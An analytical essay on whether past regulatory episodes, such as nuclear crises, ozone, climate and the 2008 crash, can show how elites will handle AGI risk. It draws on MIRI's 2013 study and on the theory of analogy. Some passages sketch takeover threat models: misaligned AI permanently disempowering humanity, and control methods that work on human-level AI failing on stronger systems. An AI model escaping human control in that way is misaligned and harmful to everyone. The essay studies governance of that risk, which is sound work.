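# Using past regulatory episodes to judge whether elites will handle advanced AI risk wisely

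## The question and why past cases were used to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some definitions are slightly stricter. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) requires human level or better in every cognitive area, and notes that some experts now expect such a system this decade. The fear is that somebody will build AGI before anyone knows how to keep its aims in line with human ones. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI able to disempower humanity permanently is practically possible by 2100, that incentives and coordination problems (situations in which all would gain from acting together but each has reason not to act alone) will then lead somebody to build it, and that making it safe looks like a hard technical problem.

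How advanced AI turns out depends a good deal on elites, meaning the political leaders, senior officials, regulators and heads of leading firms whose decisions settle how a society meets a large risk. Nobody has yet seen elites handle AGI from beginning to end, but they have handled other large risks. A forecaster can reason from those by historical analogy, on the basis that a past case that resembles the present one in some respects may also resemble it in another. Nielsen (2024) describes supplying enough safety for powerful new technology as a recurring challenge, in fields from climate change to genetic engineering. If he is right, earlier cases ought to provide some information about the next one. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) is pessimistic about what past cases imply. He would welcome humankind repeatedly postponing strong AI until it could guarantee its safety,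 but he sees little reason in history to count on that.

### The question in 2013

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of smarter-than-human AI, tried to work through past cases one by one. In a post called *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked whether people could trust elites to manage the arrival of human-level AI without the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky were calling for.

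The question was practical because it asked about special efforts. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, the study that came out of it, ties the answer to how people should divide their effort between AGI risk and other concerns. If governments and firms would do the necessary work anyway, outsiders who start early would mostly duplicate it, and their money would do more good elsewhere, but if elites would handle the risk badly, early outside work could matter a great deal.

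Muehlhauser began with four worries. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many people who had once believed AI was close had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. AI might also arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare. A reader asked who the "elites" were, and said that the technical upheaval likely to come before AGI tends to disrupt social hierarchies, so the people in charge by then may not much resemble those in charge now.

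In a follow-up post of June 2013, *Elites and AI*, he and two interns also collected what researchers and commentators had said on the subject. He warned that the sample represented no particular group and gave no strong evidence about the truth. Opinions were divided on whether elites would handle AI well, as one might expect of guesses about an event with no precedent.

In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) had begun a sister project that June on whether anyone can usefully influence an event decades away through narrowly targeted action. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, carried out the investigation. Muehlhauser told him that he was less interested in abstract arguments than in historical data, and that he wanted to know whether the seemingly analogous cases were analogous in the ways that mattered.

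An early exchange about *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that projected resource shortages, illustrates the method. Sinick wanted to stop investigating the book because its authors were around thirty or younger, mostly lacked strong records, and seemed to have missed the obvious point that people substitute one resource for another. Muehlhauser asked him to check whether the projections had in fact failed, and whether the authors had really missed substitution or had reasons to think it wouldn't matter. Without answers, he wrote, the case could not change anyone's view, and all they had was a prior guess based on age and prestige.

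MIRI then asked Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the invention of AGI in some ways. It committed to publishing the whole email exchange, with minor editing, whatever the conclusions.

### The argument for hope

Muehlhauser's post also contained a case for the other side. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run risks of AI, adding that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details and that he himself did not endorse the argument. It runs as follows:

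1. If visible signals precede AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals will probably precede AI.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If elites take safety measures, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

The claim that elites act on warnings relies on precedent. In support, Muehlhauser cited effective measures against asteroid risk, the large resources that governments devote to climate change, and the growing availability of information. He countered that elites often fail to take effective action despite plenty of warning. His post therefore uses climate change both as a sign that elites respond and as an example of their failure. The same ambiguity appears in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, where Chatonsky (2026) judges the world's climate effort insufficient but enormous compared with what it has done about AI.

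The hopeful side also argued that self-interest would encourage caution, since climate change mostly hurts other people, whereas an AI disaster would kill the decision-makers and their families too. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, made a similar argument in a radio discussion. She said that somebody would have profited from a German victory with the atomic bomb, but nobody profits if AI runs away and kills everyone. A commenter replied that these interests are obviously not aligned, because cautious people still give up money, pride, and the chance of publishing first, while the harm from recklessness falls on the whole world, as with carbon emissions. The economist James Miller extended the objection by imagining a horse that is unlikely to win a race, in a world that ends if it loses. A bettor should stake everything on that horse, because the bet will either pay off or stop mattering.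 An investor in dangerous AI could reason the same way, in which case Salamon's observation, though true, would not restrain anyone.

The case for expecting visible signals before AI arrives is mostly about technology. Conceptual insights often need years of tweaking; performance in vision, speech and games has mostly improved smoothly; and tests of human-level performance should come faster as AI approaches, and shape opinion. Muehlhauser put the chance of AI arriving without such signals at more than 10 percent. Another participant was more worried that the signals would come late, leaving less time for basic research, than that they would never come. Leicht gives a recent version of the premise, with even later timing, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He expects AI to become a much bigger political issue once human-level systems are in wide use, which would warn people about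 superintelligence but come too late to warn them about AGI.

Muehlhauser listed several reasons why the measures elites take might be sufficient: leaders have simple ways to find the best experts (Nobel prizes, for instance), the easiest AI designs to build may also be easy to steer, early AI systems could help solve safety problems, and arms races are not insurmountable. He still expected the measures to fall short. The cryptographer Wei Dai explained how that could happen. Reward and punishment, trade and legal institutions may all control an AI of roughly human ability but might fail on one far more able. Dai argued that years of success with the weaker systems would lull elites into false security, while methods that work on stronger systems would need philosophical work started long in advance. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, saw the same gradual progress as a reason for confidence,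 because before each hard control problem people will have faced a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. Dai and Christiano agree about the sequence of events but differ on whether solving the easy problems teaches anyone how to solve the hard ones.

Muehlhauser noted that the argument, as stated, is not deductively valid. Each "probably" in it also makes the conclusion less certain. With invented figures of 90 percent for visible signals, 80 percent for elites acting on them and 70 percent for the measures being enough, the chance of a good result by this route is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. Past regulatory episodes are mainly evidence about the second figure, whether elites will act. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will give visible signals, which depends on how the technology develops, or about whether a given safety measure will work on an AI system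 that hasn't been built yet.

### Sinick's optimism and Muehlhauser's "probably not"

Sinick, who did the case research for MIRI, was more hopeful than Muehlhauser, who commissioned it. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's post, Sinick wrote that he expected elites to handle AI risk about as well as human limitations allow. He was surprised by how well the world had averted disaster. Armies had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed, and assassins had killed political leaders far less often than he would have guessed. He also argued that people who care nothing for the far future would still want to avoid a catastrophe in their own lifetimes. He thought that powerful people tend to be the most rational, and increasingly so. Information about the dangers was spreading, and society could check risks more thoroughly than in the 1940s, when the Manhattan Project, as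 he understood it, dismissed without much double-checking the idea that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

Each of these drew criticism. On the nuclear record, commenters cited the Cuban missile crisis and false alarms in early-warning systems, and one saw little to admire in a record of nearly destroying ourselves. Another pointed to people such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who held back a report of incoming missiles because he believed it was false. If low-ranking people kept the peace by withholding information from their superiors, elites deserve little of the credit. Another objection was that survivorship bias distorts the record, since fewer people would be around to discuss a nuclear war if one had happened. The reply was that most of humanity would probably have survived, so the distortion is small. Sinick acknowledged the close calls but said he had expected worse,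 and he treated the nuclear record as one input among many.

Sinick's claim about rationality fared less well. A critic objected that people in power have shown they can gain a reputation in a particular field, which is weak evidence of good judgement about an unfamiliar technology. The critic added that politicians benefit from sincerely believing whatever they need to say. Sinick answered that leaders have advisers, that advisers listen to scientists, and that the arguments about AI are no harder than those about global warming. On the atmosphere question, the facts were partly against him. Readers of the follow-up post pointed out that physicists had done calculations before the first test, although the formal report dates from August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. One participant thought this report showed more honest curiosity than a later safety review of an American particle collider,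 which read to him like public relations. He admitted that two documents don't make a trend, but they point in the opposite direction to the one Sinick proposed.

In June 2013, Muehlhauser answered "probably not", but added that the question deserved more investigation. He based this on the replies already described: warnings go ignored, there is a real chance of no warning, and measures fall short.

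### Three meanings of "wisely"

Some of this disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Handling a risk wisely can mean that the outcome was good, that elites decided well given what they knew at the time, or that they did well enough for outside effort to have added little.

In an invented town, engineers tell the council that the levee has a one-in-ten chance of failing next spring and that the repair is cheap. The council does nothing, and the spring is dry. The decision was bad even though the outcome was good, and a residents' group that forced the repair through would have removed a one-in-ten chance of a flood. In a second invented town, the council orders a survey and follows it exactly. A retired hydrologist working alone then finds old flood marks that the surveyors had no reason to look for, and these show that the levee needs another metre. The council decided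 well, but it still took an outsider to discover that the levee was too low.

In his remark about two nuclear weapons, Sinick judged elites by outcome. In the study, he judged the Cuban missile crisis by process, faulting leaders for the way they ran the risk of all-out war even if the chance of it was only 1 percent or so. His optimism about AI was of a third kind. He said explicitly that he was not calling the risk low, since humanity might recognise that building AI meant near-certain extinction, forbid it, and still see the ban fail at some point in the next 10,000 years. But if people were going to do the best anyone could hope for, outsiders could not reduce the danger by much.

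MIRI needed that last standard for its decision, but it is the hardest to apply to history because it requires judging what extra effort would have achieved. Muehlhauser anticipated this difficulty in the sister project, where he referred Sinick to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on the pitfalls of counterfactual history. The process standard is also hard to apply. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses the distinctive features of a world with superintelligent machines to identify considerations that policy should weigh more heavily there. On this approach, a decision process that was good enough for refrigerants or mortgages could be inadequate for AI.

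### What the study reported

MIRI's main result was a preliminary list of six features that a past case should share with AGI to be informative. Judged against this list, climate change looked too unlike AGI to teach much, geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances that can damage power grids) looked far too small, and smallpox eradication was only somewhat analogous. The 2008 financial crisis gave "some small reason to be concerned", a finding that went against Sinick's own optimism. MIRI declined to offer even initial thoughts on cyberwarfare, the Cuban missile crisis and CFCs (industrial chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone) because Sinick had looked at them so briefly. MIRI admitted that the research was thin throughout. Sinick based his view of 2008 on a single book by the economist Alan Blinder, and his account of the ozone case on the first 100 pages of another book. MIRI published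 at that stage to get feedback before going on, and wrote that it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its core questions.

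## Choosing the features that make a past case informative

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for drawing valid inferences from analogies. Good and bad analogies have the same form and differ in which similarities between the two cases they rely on.

### When a resemblance counts

One approach is to count the properties that the past case shares with advanced AI. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in a further one is 0.9. But the count depends on how finely one divides the properties. Government involvement could be one likeness, or three if ministries, parliaments and treaties are listed separately. The person making the argument also chooses the list, and advocates of a comparison tend to list likenesses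 while critics list differences.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in which counting shared properties fails. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines do. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* makes the general point that an argument from many shared properties to one more needs additional premises.

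In the terms of the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, those premises should supply vertical relations. She wrote an analogy as two columns, one for each thing compared. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the columns, while vertical relations connect the properties within a column. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Those likenesses are all horizontal relations. To infer life from them, Reid also needed a vertical one, some reason to think that moons or rotation help a planet support life.

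Hesse wanted the vertical relation, the one between properties within a single case, to be causal, which is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as well, although he had only a strong correlation and no known cause.

The philosopher Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's requirement with two conditions. The past case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it. If ministers met in Geneva to discuss an old hazard and will meet there to discuss AI, the shared location has no clear connection to how they handled the hazard. But suppose they kept postponing the expense of dealing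 with it because nobody could say when it would strike. Uncertain timing is then connected to the outcome, and the remaining question is whether ministers facing AI would postpone for the same reason.

The sister project on long-range planning contains a small example. Sinick compared AI forecasting with a 1975 report on the safety of nuclear power plants and found three differences, which he and Muehlhauser published. Many people were already worried about nuclear plants, the subject was highly specialised, and the report made a huge number of small predictions, whereas AI forecasters make a few large ones. The last difference clearly affects the outcome, because a 21-volume report will get some things right by luck and a later reader can pick those out. Sinick did not explain how the other two would affect the outcome, so they may matter, but we cannot tell from the list alone.

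Even an analogy that meets Bartha's conditions shows only that a conclusion is plausible enough to investigate. Certainty would require a rule stating which features together determine the outcome. Used-car dealers can approximate such a rule, since two cars with the same year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history should be worth about the same, but nobody has one for how elites handle risk.

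### The six features

MIRI proposed that a past case can shed light on AGI if it largely shares these six features:

1. AGI may become a major threat at a time that is hard to predict.
2. The world may have very little experience of it by then.
3. A good outcome may depend on solving a difficult problem of global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
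6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people everywhere.

The study describes each feature in a single sentence and refers readers to the second email of the Sinick–Muehlhauser exchange for more detail. Bartha's standard requires a reason to think that each feature affects how well elites perform, and for most of them a reason is easy to give.

Unpredictable timing should make elites handle a risk worse. An official with a known deadline can plan backwards from it, and voters can see whether she has missed it. Without a deadline, she can always defend waiting another year, and money spent early looks wasted for as long as nothing happens.

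Inexperience with a hazard should also make regulators handle it worse, because they learn a great deal by counting accidents, looking for causes and changing the rules. With a new hazard they have no accidents to study and must rely on theory, which interested parties can dispute. This matters less if the early accidents are small and frequent, since regulators then gain experience quickly.

Whether a past problem required advance work matters because governments can be good at emergencies and bad at preparation. A finance ministry that finds billions in a weekend may never have funded ten years of research, so a well-managed emergency is a poor guide to how a government will handle a problem that only preparation can solve. Whether AI is such a problem depends on whether Dai or Christiano is right, since Christiano thinks people can do more of the work as they go.

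Strong personal incentives work in the opposite direction from the features discussed so far, since people take more care over things that could kill them. But the strength of the incentive depends on how large people think the risk is. MIRI observed that someone who thinks AI risk is large might act to save his own life, while someone who thinks it is small might agree that somebody should deal with it but leave it to others. A past case therefore matches the fifth feature only if the people in charge knew they were personally in danger.

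The size of the possible disaster, one of the two parts of the sixth feature, matters because it can be sensible to ignore a small risk. MIRI set geomagnetic storms aside for this reason. Sinick had found estimates of the expected loss ranging from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even the highest comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while Americans alone lost about $13 trillion in the 2008 crisis. A commenter on Muehlhauser's original post had instead found it worrying that Congress did nothing about storms despite a scientific consensus. The estimates vary a thousandfold and there is no figure for what protection would cost, so it is hard to say whether Congress was negligent or had more important things to do.

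The other half of the sixth feature, the worldwide benefit of a good outcome, probably makes caution harder. The more people expect to gain from AGI, the more they give up by waiting. Efforts to control a disease don't face this problem, because a disease has no such benefit for anyone to lobby for.

### Whether the past problem was easier or harder

A list of features shows whether a past case resembles AI, but where the two differ, it doesn't show whether the past problem was easier or harder.

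A difference between two cases can strengthen an analogy between them, as an example from astrobiology shows. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the analogy better supports life on ancient Mars, because life is less likely in the cold, and microbes that can survive there could more easily survive somewhere warmer.

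If elites mishandled a problem easier than AI, that is strong evidence that they will mishandle AI too, whereas success at an easier problem is only weak evidence that they will handle AI well. The reverse holds for problems harder than AI, where success is strong evidence that they will handle AI well and failure is only weak evidence that they won't.

Suppose, for illustration, that capable elites solve an easy problem 95 percent of the time and incompetent elites solve it 80 percent of the time. Incompetent elites then fail four times as often (20 percent against 5), so a failure is clear evidence of incompetence. A success is only weak evidence of capability, because both groups usually succeed. If capable elites solve a hard problem 20 percent of the time and incompetent elites solve it 5 percent of the time, a success is four times as likely from capable elites. A failure is then only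 weak evidence of incompetence, because both groups usually fail (80 percent against 95).

Weak incentives count as a condition that made a past case harder. People who had little reason to act may have failed through indifference, and might do much better with their own lives at stake. MIRI reasoned this way without stating it as a test. It discounted the record on climate change partly because the harm falls mostly on poor people in poor countries and not on policy-makers. It gave more weight to the mistakes of the Cuban missile crisis because leaders then had strong personal reasons to avoid nuclear war. MIRI was less consistent about the 2008 financial crisis. It treated the case as a weaker analogy because prevention required national coordination, while AGI may require global coordination. By the test of direction, this difference makes the failure more worrying, because national coordination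 is easier than global coordination.

The following case, also invented, combines all the features. Eight states share an inland sea. Shipowners coat their hulls with a paint that keeps barnacles off, and a chemist discovers that the paint is sterilising the fish. She expects the stocks to collapse in five to twenty years. Similar paints have already wiped out the fish in two lakes elsewhere. A safer paint exists but needs two years of trials. The ministers responsible live far from the coast and will not lose office if the fish die out. They do nothing, and the fishery collapses.

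The timing was uncertain, as it is with AI. The ministers had an easier problem in other ways, because they had two earlier disasters to learn from, only eight governments had to agree, and the advance work would have taken two years. That makes their failure look bad. But their personal incentives were much weaker, and losing a regional fishery is less serious than a global disaster, which makes the failure more excusable.

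The analyst might learn which consideration should win from the minutes of the ministers' meetings, but not from adding up the easier and harder features. If the minutes show that seven governments wanted to change paints and each refused to go first, then the governments failed at an easier form of coordination than AI may require, and the case is strong evidence of trouble. If the subject never reached the agenda, indifference is the more likely cause, and the case is a poor guide to leaders who fear for their own lives. Bartha's first condition applies here too, because the analyst has to find the feature that produced the outcome.

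If the eight states had banned the paint, their success would reassure us only slightly about AI, because they had a substitute ready and few parties to persuade. The willingness of ministers with nothing to gain to make the effort would be somewhat more reassuring.

### Kinds of coordination problem

"Difficult global coordination" covers problems that vary widely in difficulty. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett analyses why countries supply some global public goods and not others. A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing to it. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the effort to others, and no world government can compel it to contribute. Barrett concludes that the greatest successes, among them smallpox eradication and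 the protection of the ozone layer, "were relatively easy". If he is right, two of the most hopeful past cases are successes at easier problems.

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) discusses deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio, coordinating international time and mitigating climate change. These problems call for different actors and give them different incentives. His classification includes four kinds of public good that bear on AI.

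A **single best effort** is a good that one capable state, or a small group, can supply for everyone. Deflecting an asteroid is the standard example. If the country that benefits most would gain more than the total cost, it will probably pay for the whole thing out of self-interest. If no country would gain that much but the benefits to all countries together exceed the cost, they have to pool their money, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN.

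A **weakest link** good depends on whoever does least. One country that still harbours polio can reinfect the rest, so eradication needs every country to eliminate it. Barrett doubts that a treaty is the right instrument here, because treaties are voluntary but participation has to be universal.

The outcome of an **aggregate effort**, such as climate mitigation, depends on the total of everyone's contributions. According to a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Monaco and Montenegro emit so little that the effort could succeed without them. Large emitters do matter, and each gains if the others make the cuts.

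**Mutual restraint** requires states to refrain from something. Its difficulty depends heavily on whether each can tell that the others are refraining.

AI safety could be any of these, depending on one's view of the risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* fits the single-best-effort view. It proposes risk thresholds at which one central project must halt, formal safety cases before each new stage of development, and a board with binding authority over the work. If such a project can produce a safe AGI that also protects everyone from unsafe ones, the rest of the world needs to do little.

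A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that last step. Even if one organisation succeeds, he suggested, people would still have to stop everyone else from ever building an unsafe AI. Safety would then depend on the least careful developer. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* illustrates the danger with a thought experiment about a new atomic bomb that needs no uranium. Anyone can build one from the parts of a Model T engine, but a small mistake in construction destroys half the planet. The world's elites, pleased that no country can monopolise the weapon, post instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

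On other views, harm from AI builds up gradually across many ordinary systems, so safety depends on aggregate effort and a few careless firms are tolerable. People who think nobody should build AI beyond a certain level of ability are asking for mutual restraint.

The choice of view changes which past cases are relevant. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* cites the measures against asteroids as a hopeful sign. Those measures succeeded through a single best effort, so they are good evidence if one careful project can make everyone safe, but almost no evidence if a single careless builder can ruin everything. Smallpox eradication is more relevant in the second situation because it required weakest-link cooperation.

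The number of parties also affects how hard it is to cooperate. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each credibly threaten to resume polluting if the other does. In a large group, countries that carry out such a threat may mostly hurt themselves. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to cut greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead without it. According to Barrett, differences between countries can help because those that gain most can pay the others to take part.

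### CFCs, CO2 or hacking

In 2013 another commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked whether AI is like CFCs, CO2 or hacking. He wrote that the solution for CFCs was a simple ban, with high benefit at relatively low cost. He thought cap and trade, under which governments limit total emissions and let firms trade permits, was an equally simple solution for CO2. But he judged it politically unpalatable because the problem develops more slowly and the cost is far greater.

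These two cases are nearly alike on the six features. Both involve the global atmosphere, both require coordination between governments, and in both scientists warned of future harm. In the commenter's account, they differ mainly in the cost of giving up the hazard, which MIRI's list omits. That cost is plainly connected to the outcome, since even poorly motivated elites may accept a cheap remedy.

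The availability of substitutes also matters. A good substitute lowers the cost of a ban and gives the firms that sell it a reason to support one. It can also reduce the need for enforcement. Barrett notes that once enough countries adopt a new technology, others may find it in their own interest to follow.

Hacking poses a different difficulty because there is no single product to ban and anyone with a computer and some skill can try it, so defenders have to repair weaknesses one at a time. A comparison should therefore list the number of producers as a separate feature, since a handful of companies can meet in one room and inspectors can visit them all.

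Two more omitted features, visible harm and ease of verification, concern information. Visible harm helps to persuade voters and weakens the claim that the danger is speculative. Ease of verification determines whether anyone can detect cheating. Barrett's account of SARS, the respiratory disease that spread around the world within weeks, illustrates the danger when verification is hard. The Chinese authorities concealed the outbreak, and other countries could not defend themselves in time. Yet this did not break the International Health Regulations, which then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

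Readers of the MIRI study suggested further features, most of which fit under these headings. One pointed out that people were making money before 2008 and didn't want the boom to end, and that the profits drew in technically skilled people who might otherwise have worked on reducing the risk. She expected systems just short of AGI to be similarly lucrative, which would make the hazard harder to give up. Another thought nuclear weapons were by far the best comparison, partly because a country could develop them in secret and because being first, even by less than a year, brought a very large advantage. Secrecy makes verification harder, and an advantage for the leader means that whoever pauses first gives up a lot.

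AI may move between the commenter's three models over time. While only a few firms can build the most capable systems, regulators might deal with AI as they dealt with CFCs, if a safer design does nearly the same job for little more money. The problem looks more like CO2 if whole economies come to depend on the unsafe design, and like hacking once anyone can copy a dangerous system.

With a list as long as eleven features, an analyst who dislikes a case can nearly always find one that justifies dismissing it. Committing to the direction of each feature's effect before weighing the outcome makes this harder, as does asking for evidence that the feature actually influenced the people involved.

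### The score sheet

The sheet below lists MIRI's six features, then the five additions. The AI column is a provisional standard of comparison, and several of its entries depend on one's view of the risk. For each past case, the analyst fills in the facts, marks the problem as easier or harder than AI (weak incentives count as "harder"), and only then turns to the last two rows.

| Feature | AI, for comparison | The past case | Easier or harder than AI? |
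|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the threat | Hard to predict | | |
| Earlier experience | Very little | | |
| Kind of coordination | Single best effort, weakest link, aggregate effort or mutual restraint, depending on the view | | |
| Work needed in advance | Probably a lot; less if people can learn from weaker systems | | |
| Personal incentives of elites | Strong, if they believe in the danger | | |
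| Stakes | Global disaster or global benefit | | |
| Cost of giving the hazard up | High, if AGI delivers what its builders expect | | |
| Substitutes | Narrower AI tools, for some purposes | | |
| Number of producers | Few at the frontier; many if others can copy | | |
| Visibility of harm | Uncertain, and perhaps late | | |
| Ease of verification | Low, if developers can work in secret | | |
| **How elites performed** | Not yet known | | |
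| **Features that explain the result** | Not yet known | | |

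## Choosing which past cases to count

An analyst can fill in the score sheet honestly for every case and still get a misleading answer, because the result also depends on which cases were chosen. This problem came up early in MIRI's sister project on long-range planning. Muehlhauser and Sinick had listed people who looked ten or more years ahead and acted on what they foresaw, and they asked readers for more examples. One reader pointed out that many of the examples are famous for their prescience or impact, so the ratio of successes to failures among them is almost meaningless. Another compared such lists to picking out ten coin flips that landed heads and being amazed that they all did. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong, and said the project was not simply counting successes and failures. But estimating a base rate, meaning how often elites succeed or fail across a set of similar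 cases, does require counting them.

### How a list settles the answer

The project began with three examples from a paragraph that Muehlhauser and Salamon had cut from an earlier paper. The paragraph was meant to show that people sometimes reason usefully about the distant future, so all three examples were successes: the physicist Leo Szilard hiding his chain-reaction patent from the Nazis, Svante Arrhenius estimating global warming in 1896, and the 1975 report on reactor safety. The examples look weaker in the emails that Muehlhauser and Sinick published. Sinick thought Szilard's precaution was fairly obvious for a Jewish refugee. People had largely ignored Arrhenius, who expected warming to do good. The reactor report predicted one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500, though the report had not covered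 that type of reactor.

Choosting famous cases can also overrepresent failures, because disasters lead to inquiries and books, while people may have nothing to remember when officials prevent one. Suppose officials receive 100 serious warnings and handle 60 well and 40 badly, and people later remember 30 of the failures but only 6 of the successes. Anyone working from memory would conclude that elites fail 83 percent of the time (30 out of 36), but the true rate is 40 percent.

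Prevention can even make it unclear whether there was a danger. One of Muehlhauser and Sinick's readers suggested the repair of the year-2000 computer bug as a case of people acting on foresight. The European Environment Agency listed the same bug as a possible false alarm, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Few computers failed on 1 January 2000, as one would expect whether the repairs worked or were never needed.

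An episode's start and end dates matter as much as the choice of episode. An analyst would count ozone depletion as a failure if the episode ends when the damage appears, but as a success if it starts at the Montreal Protocol. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) includes CFC damage to the ozone layer in a collection about late responses to early warnings. Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol* reports that every UN member state eventually joined the treaty and that countries phased out more than 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

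No list of past cases can include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. The record would show no extinction whether the chance of one in the last century was one in a thousand or one in two, so on this argument our survival doesn't help us tell which it was. Some philosophers disagree, because we are more likely to be alive to ask the question if the risk was low.

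The distortion is smaller for disasters that leave survivors. Suppose a crisis had an even chance of ending in a war that would halve the number of people who later look back on it. Averaging over both possibilities, a third of the people looking back would remember a war, rather than half. Near misses suffer much less from this problem because the people involved live to report them, and an analyst can learn from them some of what they would have learned from the missing catastrophes.

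### A rule for choosing cases before seeing the outcomes

Most of these distortions arise because the outcome brings a case to the analyst's attention. The analyst can avoid that by letting a case in when somebody gave a warning, whatever happened afterwards:

1. Say in advance what counts as a warning, for example a written alert to officials, from a competent body, about harm above a stated size.
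2. Find a list that somebody compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, such as the register of national risks that the British government has published since 2008. Take every case that qualifies, or draw at random if there are too many.
3. Start each episode at the warning and end it after a fixed number of years.
4. Keep the warnings that proved false.
5. Decide what good and bad handling would look like before reading how the episode ended.

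Only then should the analyst apply MIRI's six features, and only with information that people had at the start.

A reader of the MIRI study asked why it had left out the world wars, since establishment figures such as John Maynard Keynes had predicted the second one decades ahead. People remember his warning partly because it came true, so an analyst who counts it must also count the other grave forecasts of its day, including those that came to nothing.

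The rule excludes hazards that nobody warned about, so it gives no rate for them. Cases with warnings are the right ones for testing the argument for hope, which is that elites will act if visible signals come first.

### Geomagnetic storms and the size test

MIRI judged geomagnetic storms too small to count by comparing their expected losses, at most $1.5 trillion over fifty years, with the $13 trillion cost of the 2008 financial crisis. It treated the crisis as about a one-in-fifty-year event, so the periods match. But the storm figure is a forecast that averages quiet years with terrible ones, while the 2008 figure is the cost of a disaster that had already happened. A forecaster in 2005 would probably have put the expected cost of bad mortgages far lower. This kind of test counts only hazards whose worst case has already occurred, so it leaves out any that elites managed to prevent.

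The cut-off is also hard to defend when these losses are compared with what an AI catastrophe could cost. World output in 2013 was roughly $75 trillion a year. A catastrophe that ended all output for fifty years would cost about $3,750 trillion, even without economic growth. The 2008 loss is about 0.35 percent of that, and the highest storm estimate is about 0.04 percent. If size alone rules out storms, it should probably rule out 2008 as well.

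The size of a risk affects how much we can infer from its neglect. Suppose a single payment of $10 billion (an invented figure) would halve the losses from storms. If storms cause $30 billion in losses a year, the highest estimate, the payment would recover its cost in eight months, and refusing to make it would be negligent. If they cause $30 million a year, the lowest estimate, recovering the cost would take more than 600 years, and refusing would be sensible.

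At either figure, we would learn something from whether officials asked for an estimate before deciding to do nothing. If they never asked, that shows how their government treats rare disasters, and it may treat larger ones the same way. A decision to do nothing after seeing an estimate shows only that the government can do the calculation. Neglect of a small tail risk (an improbable but very damaging outcome) can therefore still be evidence about attention to tail risk in general, but it is weak evidence, because people have better reasons to ask for an estimate when more is at stake.

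The same standard should apply to hopeful cases such as asteroid defence. A commenter on the sister project estimated that asteroid tracking had cost about $100 million and had removed, generously, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The commenter reckoned that, at that price, removing a 9 percent risk would be worth at least $9 trillion, and that governments and large foundations would step in well before the case became that strong. This assumes they believe the risk estimate, which is much of what is disputed about AI. But a sample that includes a small risk that got attention should also include a small risk that may have been neglected.

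### Cuba, Iraq and Covid-19

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war before the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw them. The leaders succeeded if judged by the outcome, but Sinick criticized how they handled the risk.

We can learn very little about how well leaders handled a crisis from the fact that it ended peacefully. If leaders went through ten crises with a 1 percent chance of war in each, all ten would end peacefully about 90 percent of the time. With a 0.1 percent chance, that would rise to 99 percent. Someone who saw only ten peaceful endings could hardly tell the reckless leaders from those who ran a tenth of the risk. Yet if a war would kill 200 million people, a 1 percent chance of it means two million expected deaths per crisis, compared with 200,000 at 0.1 percent.

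Evidence about the Cuban missile crisis therefore has to come from how leaders behaved, and it is mixed. They let a dispute over missiles escalate until war was possible. But each side made concessions under great pressure, and in 1963 they set up a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. An analyst who ends the episode in October 1962 misses that the same leaders learned something from it. This is somewhat reassuring about AI if the first serious crisis is survivable.

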